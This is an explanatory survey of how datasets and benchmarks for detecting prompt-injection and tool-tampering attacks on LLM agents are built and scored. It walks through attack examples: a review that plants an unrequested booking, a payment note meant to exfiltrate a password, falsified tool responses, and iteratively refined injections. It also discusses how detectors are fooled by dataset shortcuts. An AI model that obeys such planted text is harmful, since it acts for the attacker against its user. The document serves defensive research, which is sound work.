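# Building and evaluating benchmarks for detecting attacks on LLM agents

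## What an attack detector for agents sees, and how it is scored

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) carries out a user's task by calling software tools, for example to search a mailbox, read a web page or make a payment. The result of each call affects the agent's next action. Strangers write much of the text that tools return, so an attacker can plant instructions in it. The model receives instructions and data as one stretch of text with no formal boundary between them, so the agent may follow the planted instructions as if they came from the user.

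One defence is a detector, a classifier that scores how likely a text, or a record of what an agent did, is to be an attack. Developers train detectors on collections of benign and attacked examples and compare the detectors on benchmarks, which are other such collections with fixed scoring rules. Much of the research on these benchmarks is in preprints from 2026, several by one or two authors.

### Tool calls and the Model Context Protocol

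In a tool call, the agent sends a tool's name and arguments, and the tool sends back a response. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used open standard for this exchange. In an example from *Tools* (2026), part of the MCP specification, the request contains the name `get_weather` and the argument "New York", and the result contains a line of text with the temperature. The format does not distinguish text that the tool's owner wrote from text that the tool fetched from elsewhere.

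The Model Context Protocol (MCP) treats each request as independent and does not define a session, meaning the full record of one agent run on one task. According to the protocol's architecture page, the conversation history stays with the host, the application that runs the agent, and each tool server receives only the information it needs. One server's record of its own calls may therefore contain only part of an attack. To get the whole session, a researcher or operator has to assemble it from the host's log or from a monitor on the traffic.

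### One attacked session

*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of an attack. A user asks whether a dentist has good reviews on a health application, and the agent calls the review tool with the dentist's identifier. The tool returns a record with a reviewer's name, a rating of 4 and the text of the review, in which the attacker has written an instruction to book an appointment. The agent then calls the booking tool and makes an appointment the user didn't ask for.

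The second call names a real tool and passes valid arguments, and in another session it could be what the user wanted. Only the user's request and the preceding response show that something went wrong. If the agent had only answered the question about reviews, the attack would have failed, but the record would still contain the attacker's text.

### Three ways to tamper with a session

The dentist example is an indirect prompt injection because the attacker plants an instruction in material that the agent retrieves. *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) defines prompt injection more generally as a change to the data of a target task that makes the application accomplish a different, injected task.

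Some datasets also contain attacks with no planted instruction. In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) considers altered arguments, where the adversary replaces a legitimate file path or identifier with another, and falsified responses, where a compromised server returns "false" for a safety check that should read "true". A detector that looks for text resembling a command would find nothing in either. In RAS-Eval, the public collection of agent sessions that Zavrak mainly uses, 81.9% of the attacks combine the two manipulations, 11.1% change only the response and 7.2% change only the arguments.

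A detector's score depends on the mix of attacked sessions in the test set. In one test run, Zavrak's detector flagged 87% of the 527 sessions with both changes, but only 37% of the 57 with altered arguments alone. The second figure is imprecise because it comes from so few sessions in a single run, but a lower rate is plausible, since substituting one file path changes very little text.

### Whether the agent obeys, and whether the detector flags

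The best-known benchmarks in this area measure how often attacks succeed against an agent or a model:

- InjecAgent pairs 17 user instructions with 62 attacker instructions, 1,054 cases in all, and counts how often an agent that receives the attacker's text in a simulated tool response goes on to execute it.
- AgentDojo, by Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), runs agents on 97 tasks in simulated office, chat, travel and banking environments, with 629 security cases, and measures how many user tasks and how many attacker goals they complete.
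- BIPIA, by Yi, Kiciman and colleagues (2023), inserts instructions into emails, web pages, tables, news articles and code answers, and measures how often a model's reply follows them, without any tool calls.

An attack's success rate depends on both the attack and the agent. On the same InjecAgent cases, Zhan and colleagues measured success rates of 23.6% against GPT-4 steered by a prompt and 6.6% against a version of GPT-4 fine-tuned for tool use, counting only usable outputs. The planted text was identical, so whether an attack succeeded cannot serve as a label for whether a text contains one.

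A detection benchmark needs labelled examples, and many of them must be benign so that false alarms can be counted. InjecAgent has no benign cases. AgentDojo's user tasks can run without an attack, but the benchmark reports outcomes of whole runs, so Liu (2026) had to build the labelled examples separately for *Passing the Test You Trained On*. Liu ran the known correct tool calls for each task in a clean environment to get benign outputs, then planted attacks and ran the same calls again. Liu labelled an output as injected if it differed from its clean counterpart. Searching for the attacker's words would not have been enough, because AgentDojo re-wraps long text when it formats an output.

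Researchers sometimes score a detector by how often attacks succeed with it in place. *Defending against Indirect Prompt Injection by Instruction Detection* (2025) filters BIPIA's texts with a detector, attacks a model with whatever passes, and divides the successes by the total number of samples. The result depends on both how many attacks the detector misses and how many of those the model follows. It is 10% if the detector misses 20 of 100 attacks and the model follows half of those, but also if the detector misses all 100 and the model follows a tenth. False alarms don't affect this figure. In AgentDojo they show up indirectly as failed user tasks, but they are mixed with ordinary failures, since the models of 2024 solved fewer than 66% of its tasks even with no attack present.

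The label also depends on what the detector is for. *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026), a benchmark of 12,536 synthetic sessions, labels a session positive only if the agent acted on the injection. Sessions in which the agent resisted are negatives, as are benign sessions made to resemble an attack (hard negatives). Liu's rule labels the text alone, without involving an agent. An alarm on a resisted injection is therefore an error in AgentDrift but a correct detection in Liu's data. Both choices seem defensible. Stopping an agent that has already ignored the attacker needlessly ends the user's task, but a filter that runs before the agent reads the text cannot base its decision on how the agent responds.

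### One output, one step or a whole session

The smallest unit a detector classifies is a single tool output. Liu's detectors screen each output before it enters the model's context, and the deployment either drops a flagged output or stops the task and asks a human. Because errors add up over a task, a detector that flags 1% of benign outputs disrupts nearly 10% of harmless tasks if each task produces ten outputs and the errors are independent.

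A step is one tool call with its arguments and response. AgentDrift labels each of its 71,024 steps as benign, injection point, hijacked or failed injection. In the dentist session, the call that retrieves reviews would be the injection point, and the booking would be the hijacked step. These labels let an operator see which actions to reverse and which source to distrust.

Zavrak's detector classifies the whole session after the last call. It can use everything that happened, but it can no longer prevent the booking. Zavrak proposes it for audits and investigations. A detector can also classify more than one unit. In *DriftNet*, Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) train a detector that reads a logged session and gives a verdict on the whole session and a label for each step.

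Detectors also differ in what they receive as input:

- **Metadata:** the names and order of the tools, the length of each response, perhaps a numerical fingerprint of the arguments. An operator can log these without reading anyone's mail.
- **Content:** the text of arguments and responses.
- **Internals:** the activations or attention weights of the agent's own model, which an outside monitor of a closed commercial model cannot obtain.

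Zavrak compared metadata with content on RAS-Eval, using tasks absent from training. The AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.640 for metadata and 0.917 for content. This is one preprint with one main dataset, and the metadata figure varied widely over three runs (a standard deviation of 0.106). RAS-Eval's attacks mostly change what passes through the tools rather than which tools are chosen, which puts metadata at a disadvantage. The dentist session might be easier to detect from metadata, since a booking call after a question about reviews is odd in itself.

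Detectors that read a model's internals can also score well. Pinjari and Saint-Germain cite probes of hidden states that reach an AUROC above 0.90 on eight models. They also cite a study warning that near-perfect results from such probes can come from incidental correlations.

Context outside the calls can matter as much as the calls themselves. AgentDrift gives the detector the user's request and a list of the user's contacts, because forwarding a document to an attacker may look the same in the log as forwarding it to a colleague.

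### Computing the scores

Developers divide their examples into training, validation and test data. They fit the detector on the training data, use the validation data for choices such as when to stop training or where to set the alarm threshold, and keep the test data for the final score. Zavrak uses 70% of the examples for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. A purely random division can put the same task in both the training and test data. Dividing by task prevents this, and the choice of method can change the score considerably.

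Suppose a test set contains 100 benign and 20 attacked sessions. The detector gives each session a score between 0 and 1 and flags those above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, it flags 15 attacked and 10 benign sessions. Raising the threshold to 0.8 reduces these to 8 attacked sessions and 1 benign one.

| Measure | Definition | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | flagged attacks ÷ all attacks | 15/20 = 75% | 8/20 = 40% |
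| False-positive rate (FPR) | flagged benign ÷ all benign | 10/100 = 10% | 1/100 = 1% |
| Precision | flagged attacks ÷ everything flagged | 15/25 = 60% | 8/9 = 89% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 0.67 | 0.55 |

Detection at 1% FPR is the recall at the threshold where 1% of benign examples trigger an alarm. In this example, it is 40%. Liu prefers this measure because a detector that screens every tool output processes benign text far more often than attacks. The measure requires many benign examples. With only 100, a single odd session sets the threshold, and one false alarm is statistically compatible with a true false-positive rate of about 5%. Liu also chooses the threshold on the same benign examples used to compute the score, and acknowledges that this favours the detectors. An operator has to choose the threshold in advance.

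Precision depends on the mix of the test set as well as on the detector, and it falls as attacks become rarer. F1 depends on the mix too, and it comes in two versions. AgentDrift computes F1 for the attacked class, as in the table, while "macro" F1 averages that value with the F1 for the benign class. At the 0.5 threshold, the same detector has an F1 of 0.67 for the attacked class and 0.92 for the benign class, so its macro F1 is 0.79. Zavrak lists macro F1 among the measures, but the 0.958 given for XGBoost, a tree-based classifier, fits the attacked-class version much better. With its reported recall of 92.7% and FPR of 7.1%, and RAS-Eval's overall mix of sessions, attacked-class F1 is about 0.96 and macro F1 about 0.87. The F1 values of different detectors are worth comparing only after checking which version each one is.

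The other two measures need no threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, equals the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random benign example, with ties counted half. The invented set has 20 × 100 = 2,000 pairs of one attack and one benign example. If the attack scores higher in 1,800 and ties in 40, the AUROC is 1,820/2,000 = 0.91. A detector with an AUROC this high can still miss 12 of 20 attacks, as in the right-hand column of the table.

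AUPRC is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall as the threshold varies. Random scores give a precision close to the prevalence (the share of attacks among all examples) at every level of recall, so the chance level for AUPRC is the prevalence. In the invented set, that is 20/120, or about 0.17.

Random scores can get a very high AUPRC on real datasets. Zavrak reports an AUPRC of 0.974 on RAS-Eval and 0.758 on ATBench, a collection of shorter sessions. Attacks make up 86% of RAS-Eval and half of ATBench, so if the test sets have roughly the same mix, random scores would get about 0.86 on RAS-Eval and 0.50 on ATBench. The detector also has a higher AUROC on RAS-Eval (0.917 against 0.762), but an AUPRC of 0.974 is much less impressive there than it would be on a balanced dataset.

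## Datasets made by running agents and recording them

Attacks make up 86% of RAS-Eval because its makers could generate dozens of attacks for one task, but recorded only a handful of benign runs of it. They ran agents and logged the results, and most datasets of real agent behaviour come from some version of this procedure:

1. Choose tasks and the tools they need, and set up a starting state, such as a calendar with one meeting in it.
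2. Run one or more models on each task without an attack, and log every call with its arguments and response.
3. Run the tasks again with an attack in place, and log those runs too.
4. Decide which runs count as attacked.
5. Drop unusable runs, for example those in which the agent never called a tool.

Several of these choices can give a detector a way to separate the two classes without recognising an attack.

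### How 80 tasks became 3,802 attacks

Fu, Yuan and Wang (2025) wrote 80 tasks for *RAS-Eval*, in which agents handle things such as calendars, alarms, files, databases and web searches. They count seven scenarios, which Zavrak groups into five domains. In one task, the user asks whether any events fall between three and four o'clock on a given afternoon. The task file contains this prompt, a calendar with a meeting at three, and the tool call that a human annotator considered necessary.

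An attack file names a task and one or more of its tool calls, and specifies a replacement for either the arguments or the response. In the calendar task, a false response might list no meetings. The software around the agent makes the substitution, so this step doesn't depend on deceiving the model.

Fu and colleagues wrote 58 attack templates, two for each of 29 tools, and then combined them. A task with *n* tools has 2*n* templates, and every non-empty selection of them gives one attack, so the maximum is 2²ⁿ − 1. If one template for each tool alters the arguments and the other alters the response, as the file format suggests, the numbers grow like this:

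| Tools in the task | Possible attacks | Attacks that alter both arguments and responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 (33%) |
| 2 | 15 | 9 (60%) |
| 3 | 63 | 49 (78%) |
| 4 | 255 | 225 (88%) |

This probably explains why 81.9% of the attacks in RAS-Eval alter both. The percentage follows from the enumeration and isn't evidence of what attackers do, although Zavrak calls the combined form the most common one in practice. The enumeration also makes a few tasks account for most of the attacks, because one task with three tools can produce as many attacks as 21 tasks with one tool each.

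Fu and colleagues use the same injected content wherever a given tool occurs, so the 3,802 attacks are less varied than their number suggests. If a training task and a test task share a tool, the same injected content can appear in both, even when a researcher has kept the tasks separate.

### One model under attack, eight without

For the benign sessions, Fu and colleagues ran eight models on all 80 tasks, for a total of 640 combinations. Zavrak found 605 of these usable. In the other 35, the agent had called no tool or the public release had no record of the run. The attack runs all used a single model, glm-4-flash, and 3,797 of them contain at least one tool call.

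A detector can therefore do well by recognising glm-4-flash. At most 80 of the 605 benign sessions come from that model, one for each task. A detector that flagged every glm-4-flash session and nothing else would catch all the attacks and raise false alarms on at most 13% of the benign sessions, giving an AUROC of at least 0.93. Zavrak's main detector reached 0.917 on unseen tasks.

Zavrak tested whether session metadata reveals which model produced a session. A classifier was trained on benign sessions only to identify those produced by glm-4-flash from tool names, response lengths and argument fingerprints. Its AUROC was 0.41, below chance, so metadata doesn't seem to reveal the model. However, the low value may come from the test's design. If sessions were split into folds at random, then for each glm-4-flash session tested, the classifier would usually have trained on other models' runs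 of the same task, and the session would look like one of theirs.

Zavrak reports the check only for metadata, but acknowledges that text embeddings could pick up any differences in how models phrase search queries or fill in optional arguments. Training the same classifier on the embeddings would have measured how much they reveal. The released data has too few benign sessions to restrict the whole evaluation to glm-4-flash. Someone with access to the model could run the 80 benign tasks several more times, or attack the other seven models as well.

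There is some evidence that Zavrak's detector does more than recognise the model. It missed far more of the sessions with altered arguments alone than of those with both kinds of change, although glm-4-flash produced both groups. A detector that relied only on the model's style should have detected both about equally well. Model identity may still contribute to the score, but no one can tell how much from the released data.

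### Adding benign behaviour

Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues (2026) built the larger of their two datasets in *Agent-Sentry* for the same reason, a shortage of benign runs. Their system learns from earlier runs what an agent normally does and blocks actions outside that range, so it needs many examples of normal behaviour. They began with seven existing agents, four from AgentDojo and three from AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks. The seven agents come with 146 user tasks and 63 attacker tasks. They kept 670 runs, 126 benign and 544 attacked. Only 11 of the benign runs are from the shopping agent.

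Sequeira and colleagues also object to the wording of the original tasks. A typical AgentDojo prompt asks the agent to read a file and pay the bill in it, so the account number, amount and payment reference all come from a file that an attacker may have edited. They expect real users to state at least one of these details, for example by giving the account number and letting the agent look up the amount. This matters for any detector that considers where an argument came from, because in the original tasks a legitimate payment and a hijacked one can both take the account number from an untrusted file.

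They therefore had an LLM propose new tasks from each agent's tools and environment, and ran the agent on every proposed task to check that the task worked. This produced 757 task specifications. They added 3,734 paraphrases of the prompts, because an agent often looks up different things when the same request is worded differently. They paired the new user tasks with the existing attacker tasks. The dataset now has 5,380 runs, 3,299 benign and 2,081 attacked, which reduces the share of attacks from 81% to 39%. Half of the attacked runs come from the banking agent.

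Even with about 30 times as many prompts, the new set does not cover the behaviour in the old one. In cross-validation on the new runs, the Agent-Sentry version with a trained classifier let 96.4% of benign runs through. When trained on the new runs and tested on the original ones, it let only 64.4% of benign runs through. Sequeira and colleagues attribute the drop to tool sequences missing from the new set and to the old prompts that delegate everything to a file. Some users will surely write "pay the bill in this file", and the system would stop many of these requests, even if the criticism of the old prompts is right.

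Ordinary agent benchmarks also provide benign runs, since they record agents working with no attacker present. Zavrak takes 832 such sessions, known as mcpbench, from the public Hugging Face collection cx-cmu/agent_trajectories and labels them all benign. These sessions come from a different agent framework than RAS-Eval's and have no attacked counterparts, so in a pooled dataset, anything peculiar to that framework predicts the benign label.

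### Adding attacks to ordinary benchmarks

Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) also start from ordinary benchmarks in *METAPI*, but create the missing attacks. They argue that benchmarks of agent ability grow faster than security benchmarks and already contain realistic tools and tasks. MetaPI first runs an agent on a task without an attack. An LLM then searches the log for places where an outsider could have written something, and proposes what that outsider might want. A second LLM writes the malicious text and revises it over up to 12 rounds. Finally, MetaPI puts the text into the original environment and runs the agent again.

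In one example, the user asks the agent to request dinner money from friends who haven't paid yet. The agent reads the user's note about the dinner and the transaction history in the payment app Venmo. Stephen, a friend who has already paid, controls the free-text note on his payment. He could use it to make the agent request $300 from another friend, Jamie, instead of the $31 Jamie owes, or to make it send Stephen the user's Venmo password.

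Wang and colleagues count an outsider's attempt to influence an agent as an attack only if its goal goes beyond what the owner of the text may decide. A job applicant may claim in a résumé to be a security expert, even falsely, but may not instruct the agent to hire them. A company may change the amount on its own bill, but an unrelated email that changes the amount is an injection. The rule doesn't restrict the goals of people with no part in the task, such as the sender of that email. Without such a rule, a dataset could label an ordinary inflated invoice as an injection, and a detector would have to learn to treat invoices as suspicious.

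Wang and colleagues applied MetaPI to 50 tasks from each of three benchmarks: AppWorld (personal assistants), VitaBench (customer service) and Terminal-Bench (command-line work). After quality checks, 183 attacks on 107 of the 150 tasks remained. In 104 of the attacks, the attacker changes an action the agent would have taken anyway, like the request to Jamie, and in the other 79 the attacker adds a new action. With no defence, between 44% and 50% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the benchmark.

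MetaPI measures agents and defences rather than providing a labelled dataset for detectors, but its logs could become one. Each attack has a corresponding benign run of the same task, so if the same model performs both runs, a detector cannot tell them apart by recognising the model. The results still depend on which LLM writes the attacks. On AppWorld, three of the LLMs wrote attacks that succeeded at least half the time, while a GPT model's success rate was 29% because it often refused to write them. LLMs also choose where to place the attacks and what goals to give them, and Wang and colleagues concede that this step is hard to verify fully.

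Two detection-based defences, MELON and PromptArmor, had reported attack success rates near zero on AgentDojo. On MetaPI's version of AppWorld, 35.4% of attacks succeeded against each of them, compared with 50.0% against an undefended agent. MetaPI both changes the environment and improves the attacks round by round, so the comparison with AgentDojo cannot separate their effects.

### Labelling by attempt or by success

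Suppose Stephen's payment note contains the instruction to send him the password. The run can go several ways, and three datasets would treat it differently:

| What the agent does | RAS-Eval as Zavrak uses it: was this an attack run? | MetaPI: did the agent request the harmful call? | Agent-Sentry: did the harm occur? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never opens the transaction history | attacked | failed attack | left out |
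| Reads the note and ignores it | attacked | failed attack | left out |
| Tries to send the password, but the tool returns an error | attacked | successful attack | left out |
| Sends the password | attacked | successful attack | attacked |

Labelling by attempt is the simplest choice, because whoever sets up the run knows the label in advance. It works poorly for sessions in the first row of the table, whose logs contain nothing for a detector to find. RAS-Eval may include many such sessions. Fu and colleagues count an attack as successful if the agent called the targeted tool and the output contained the attacker's content. When the attack replaces the output, calling the tool is enough for the attack to succeed. They report a success rate of 85.65%, which leaves about 550 failed runs, and in many of these the agent may never have called the targeted tool. Zavrak's data still label such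 a session as attacked, so a detector that correctly flags nothing loses recall.

Labelling by success avoids this problem, but the dataset then depends on which attacks work against the chosen model. Sequeira and colleagues recreated their attacked runs with different wordings of the injection. The ImportantInstructions wording gave 532 attacked runs, a bare "TODO" followed by the goal gave 78, and a phrasing from InjecAgent gave 65, presumably because the agents obeyed the last two less often. A detector of suspicious text trained on all three would learn mostly from the first. A more resistant model would produce fewer attacked runs of every kind.

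Agent-Sentry's datasets leave out failed attacks, so they also can't be used to test how the system reacts to them. AgentDrift at least keeps these sessions as negatives. In use, many injections will presumably fail, and an operator will want to know whether each one sets off an alarm.

A run in which an attack succeeds also contains ordinary work. If the agent sends the password and also requests the dinner money correctly, only sending the password serves the attacker. Sequeira and colleagues label an action malicious only if the tool and its arguments match what the attacker wanted, and label all other actions benign. A detector that has to stop a run at the right moment needs a label for each action.

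### How to tell that an attack succeeded

Researchers who label runs by whether the attack succeeded need evidence of success, and three kinds are common. The easiest to check is a string planted in the attack, which a program looks for in the log. Fu and colleagues, for example, check a tool's output for the attacker's content. This check always gives the same result on the same log, but Wang and colleagues point out that exact matching can miss a leak if the agent has paraphrased or reformatted the secret. A match also doesn't prove that the attack worked, because the agent may have ignored a string that appears in a tool's response.

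Another way is to inspect the environment, to see whether money has moved or a file has changed. In a later version of RAS-Eval, with 200 ordinary tasks and 800 new attacks, Fu and colleagues record the state of the environment throughout the run and check it against formal rules about what must or must not happen. They also tested how the labels change without these full records. When malicious code was hidden inside a tool, the full records showed that every attack had succeeded, but the log of tool calls alone showed no successes. For malicious code in downloaded skill packages (instructions and scripts that extend an agent), the measured success rate was 94.5% with the full records but 20.0% with only the final state, because some of the evidence had disappeared by the end of the run.

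For indirect prompt injection, the log was nearly as good as the full records. The measured success rate was 90.0% with or without the environment, and no individual label changed. These attacks require the agent to make the harmful call itself, so the call appears in the log. A dataset limited to these attacks can therefore omit most of the extra recording, at least for goals like those in this benchmark.

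An LLM judge can read the record and decide whether the attack succeeded. This handles paraphrased leaks, but the verdict may depend on how the record is worded. Fu and colleagues took finished runs and changed only the text around the actions. They added a closing claim that everything had gone safely, added the opposite claim, condensed the record, or removed the agent's reasoning. At least one of these changes reversed the judge's security verdict in 25.4% of runs, or 40.9% when the judge could also explore the restored environment with tools. For indirect prompt injection alone, the rates were 8.5% and 15.0%. Some reversals may be ordinary variation between two readings by the same judge, and condensing a record can remove information. Still, a closing sentence by the agent under attack should not affect the label, and it had no effect when the formal rules set the label.

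Rules can also contain errors. An LLM drafted the rules for the new RAS-Eval, and after spot checks people corrected 128 of the 956 rules for task completion. When Fu and colleagues applied the method to AgentDojo, the method's security verdicts agreed with AgentDojo's own checks in 95.2% of cases. MetaPI uses rules that check for a specific call with specific arguments wherever possible, and uses an LLM judge only when success depends on the meaning of a text.

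### Real agents in simplified surroundings

The main advantage of recorded runs is that an actual model chose the tool calls, so researchers don't have to invent its detours, its mistakes or the way it usually fills in arguments.

The agent's environment is often less realistic. RAS-Eval can run its tools against live services, but some tools also have a simulated mode, in which a shared in-memory dictionary replaces the outside world. That mode has no logins, delays or network errors. Fu and colleagues counted 32 combinations of reasons for failure in real execution and 16 in simulation. A detector trained only on simulated runs may have had no examples of harmless sessions with an expired login or three retries, and could flag one as an attack.

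The events in a recording are also fixed. Sequeira and colleagues replay the same stored runs for every version of their system, which makes the comparison fair because fresh runs of the same agent would differ. But a stored run cannot show what the agent would have done after the system blocked a call. They could not use their recordings for CaMeL, a defence that changes how the agent plans and executes its task. The attacker in a recording can't react to a defence either. MetaPI can describe the defence to the LLM that writes the attacks and then run the agent again.

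The small number of benign tasks limits how precisely anyone can measure false alarms. Zavrak holds back one fifth of RAS-Eval's benign sessions for testing, or about 121 sessions from 16 tasks. Each false alarm therefore adds about 0.8 percentage points to the false-positive rate. The sessions are also not independent, because up to eight models performed each task. If a detector consistently mistakes one harmless task for an attack, its false-positive rate rises by more than six percentage points.

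## Datasets written by language models and checked by people

RAS-Eval leaves only about 16 benign tasks for testing, and recording more means running more agents. A builder can instead have a language model write whole sessions, including the user's request, the agent's tool calls and the tools' responses, without running the agent or its tools.

Generating a dataset with a language model saves the most time in labelling. Pinjari and Saint-Germain mention that experts needed about 85 hours in total to mark the step that caused each failure in a collection of 184 failure logs. At that rate, labelling their own dataset, AgentDrift, would have taken nearly 5,800 hours. Instead, they told the model which labels each session must have before it wrote the session. Builders can also generate as many examples of a rare event as they need, such as 900 sessions in which the agent obeys the attacker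 only after a delay. Recorded runs contain such sessions only if an agent happens to behave that way.

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a scenario: a task, a simulated user and a kind of attack.
2. Have a language model write the session.
3. Run a program that checks the structure, for example whether every tool exists.
4. Have an LLM judge review the content.
5. Have people read some or all of the sessions.

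### Writing AgentDrift

Pinjari and Saint-Germain's dataset dates from September 2026 and covers email, banking, web browsing, coding and medical records. Each scenario combines one of 250 tasks with a "world" consisting of an invented user, an employer, a date and three or four contacts. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote every session, along with its labels, in one response.

The instructions to the model depended on the type of session. For a full hijack, they required one to three normal steps, then a tool output containing an official-sounding planted instruction, then only steps that serve the attacker. With a looser first draft of the instructions, fewer than one in ten labels on attacked sessions were correct, so Pinjari and Saint-Germain rewrote the instructions before accepting any data.

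The structural check rejected 3,364 of 15,900 candidates. In 84% of the rejections, the agent called a tool that its domain doesn't have. Most of the rejected candidates were full hijacks in banking, where the model tended to have the agent forward data by email even though the banking domain has no email tool. The job stopped after 2,160 rejections, having produced 256 of the planned 720 sessions.

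One session that passed shows what such a check can't catch. A user wants to apply for a $10,000 loan and asks about the fees. The fee lookup returns the fees along with an invented policy requiring the bank to send sensitive information to an external "security-audit" address. The agent then adds this address as a payment beneficiary. Neither the user's request nor the planted text called for this. The model may have chosen this action because the agent couldn't send email.

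### Session categories and step labels

AgentDrift has four session categories (benign, attacked, failed attack and hard negative), and each attacked session follows one of three patterns. In the table, B stands for a benign step, I for an injection point, H for a hijacked step and F for a failed injection.

| Kind of session | Sessions | Example of labels | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 4,000 | B B B B B | The agent completes the task |
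| Attacked: full hijack | 3,136 | B B I H H H | Every step after the injection serves the attacker |
| Attacked: partial hijack | 1,500 | B I H B B | The agent obeys for one or two steps, then notices and returns to the task |
| Attacked: delayed execution | 900 | B I B H B | The agent continues the task and later takes one step for the attacker |
| Failed attack | 1,500 | B F B B | The agent refuses and completes the task |
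| Hard negative | 1,500 | B B B B | Legitimate content resembles an attack |

The labels I and F both mark a step whose response contains planted text, and differ only in what the agent does later.

Some of the patterns are harder to detect than others. Pinjari and Saint-Germain trained a logistic regression on six simple features, such as the number of steps, the number of suspicious words and whether a recipient was outside the user's contacts and their organisations. It caught 88.0% of full hijacks, but only 23.1% of delayed executions and 8.2% of partial hijacks. It also flagged 18.7% of failed attacks, compared with 10.5% of benign sessions. A dataset containing only full hijacks would have made this simple detector look much better.

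The planted text also tends to arrive at the same step within each pattern. It arrives at step 3 in 2,850 of the 3,136 full hijacks, but at step 2 in nearly all the partial hijacks, delayed executions and failed attacks. A detector can therefore guess from the step what the agent will do next, but this would not work against an attacker who plants the text at a different step.

### Hard negatives and the LLM judge

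In one hard negative, a user asks the agent to summarise an email thread and send the summary to two colleagues. One email in the thread contains a request to forward a document to the company's audit address, and the summary mentions a $5,000 payment to a vendor. All the recipients work at the company, and the agent does what the user asked, so every step is benign.

The hard negatives penalise detectors that react to vocabulary. At least one of 26 suspicious terms, such as "audit" or "transfer", occurs in 97.3% of hard negatives, 71.0% of attacked sessions and 23.9% of benign ones. A filter that flags these terms would therefore flag a larger share of the hard negatives than of the attacked sessions.

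The LLM judge made the same mistake. Pinjari and Saint-Germain used the model that wrote the sessions to review them all against a checklist. It accepted 89.6% of the benign sessions but only 6 of the 1,500 hard negatives. Its stated reason for rejecting hard negatives was that their suspicious content should be labeled malicious. It also accepted only 3.6% of the full hijacks. Some of its objections concerned the order of the labels, but a program had already confirmed that the order was correct in every session.

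Pinjari and Saint-Germain did not use these verdicts to select sessions. If they had, they would have kept only 803 of the 5,536 attacked sessions and six hard negatives, losing most of the difficult cases. They conclude that an LLM judge measures how suspicious a text looks and can't verify injection labels. Their test supports this for one model reviewing its own output. A stronger model might do better, but a builder would have to check its verdicts against human labels before relying on them.

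They then read 1,200 sessions by hand, 200 of each kind in the table, and counted a session as correct only if every step label was right. They found 99.6% correct, which leaves about five faulty sessions. The most common error was a hijacked step only loosely connected to the planted instruction, as in the loan session. Pinjari and Saint-Germain leave labelling by several independent annotators to a later release, so it is unknown how often two readers would agree.

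The audit may have been too lenient. After training the detector DriftNet on AgentDrift, Pinjari and Saint-Germain read the 12 test attacks that the detector had missed. In nine of them, the step labelled as the injection point contained no legible instruction. Finding bad labels by reading a trained detector's errors takes little effort, but it only finds those in sessions the detector got wrong.

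### Simulated users tied to one category

The most serious fault in AgentDrift arose because some computing jobs started too early. Pinjari and Saint-Germain ran six jobs at once in each domain, one for each kind of session, and all six were supposed to use the same 50 worlds from a shared file. In banking, web browsing, coding and medical records, several jobs started before the file existed, so each of them created its own set of worlds. The dataset ended up with 1,141 different worlds instead of 250, and in those four domains most worlds occur in only one kind of session.

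A detector can therefore learn that a particular invented user always gets attacked. To measure the effect, Pinjari and Saint-Germain looked up each test session's world in the training data and predicted the most common category among the training sessions with the same world. If the world was new, they predicted benign. This lookup does not use the tool calls, yet it distinguished attacked sessions from the rest with 86.1% accuracy, compared with 55.8% for always guessing "not attacked". In the four affected domains, the accuracy was between 93.3% and 98.2%. In email, where all the jobs shared one set of worlds, it was 47.7%.

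A builder can run the same test on any field that should have nothing to do with the attack:

1. List such fields, for example the simulated user, the employer, the date, the task template and the generation job.
2. For each field, predict a test session's label from the training sessions with the same value.
3. Compare the accuracy with that of always guessing the more common class, separately for each domain.

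An accuracy well above the guessing rate means there is a shortcut. The test finds only exact repetitions, so a builder should also train a small classifier on the fields to find looser patterns, such as certain surnames appearing more often in attacks.

Pinjari and Saint-Germain suggest two remedies for users of the current release. One is to replace names and addresses with placeholders that still show whether a recipient is a contact or an outsider. The other is to split the data by world, so that no test world appears in training. They plan to use a single shared set of worlds in the next release.

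Neither remedy removes all the repeated phrasing. The domain ext-audit.com appears in 28.9% of the tool outputs with planted text, and the amount $5,000 appears in 75.3% of the hard negatives. Pinjari and Saint-Germain trace this repetition to the single worked example in each set of instructions and to the model's tendency to reuse patterns. A search for duplicates would have missed the repetition, because 99.7% of the outputs with planted text are unique as whole strings. Pinjari and Saint-Germain recommend masking the attackers' domains and the amounts during testing.

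### How ATBench's sessions came about

Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) state in *ATBench* that all of its sessions are synthetic, although Zavrak describes them as real-world data. Many of the tool descriptions come from real public interfaces, but the tools did not run. A planner chooses the task, the tools and the point where something goes wrong. Separate generators then use Qwen3-235B-A22B to write the user's request, the tool calls, the tool responses and the agent's replies.

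Li and colleagues write safe and unsafe versions of the same scenario. In the safe version, the risk is absent or the agent deals with it. Having the same scenario under both labels should help prevent artefacts like the one in AgentDrift. In some sessions, an early part creates a permission or an identifier that a later part misuses.

Each unsafe session has one label for each of three dimensions. In one example, a user asks the agent to pay a supplier $150. The lookup returns an account in another company's name, and the agent pays anyway.

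| Dimension | What it describes | Categories | Label in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk source | Where the danger entered | 8 | Corrupted tool feedback |
| Failure mode | What the agent did wrong | 14 | Failure to validate tool outputs |
| Real-world harm | The main consequence | 10 | Financial and economic harm |

The "unsafe" label in ATBench covers more than attacks. The risk sources include malicious users and the agent's own mistakes. In one unsafe session with no attacker, the agent sets a patient's Covid-19 status to positive without the required verification, although a laboratory record shows a negative result. A session in which the agent resists an injection is labelled safe. A score on ATBench therefore combines detection of attacks and of ordinary errors.

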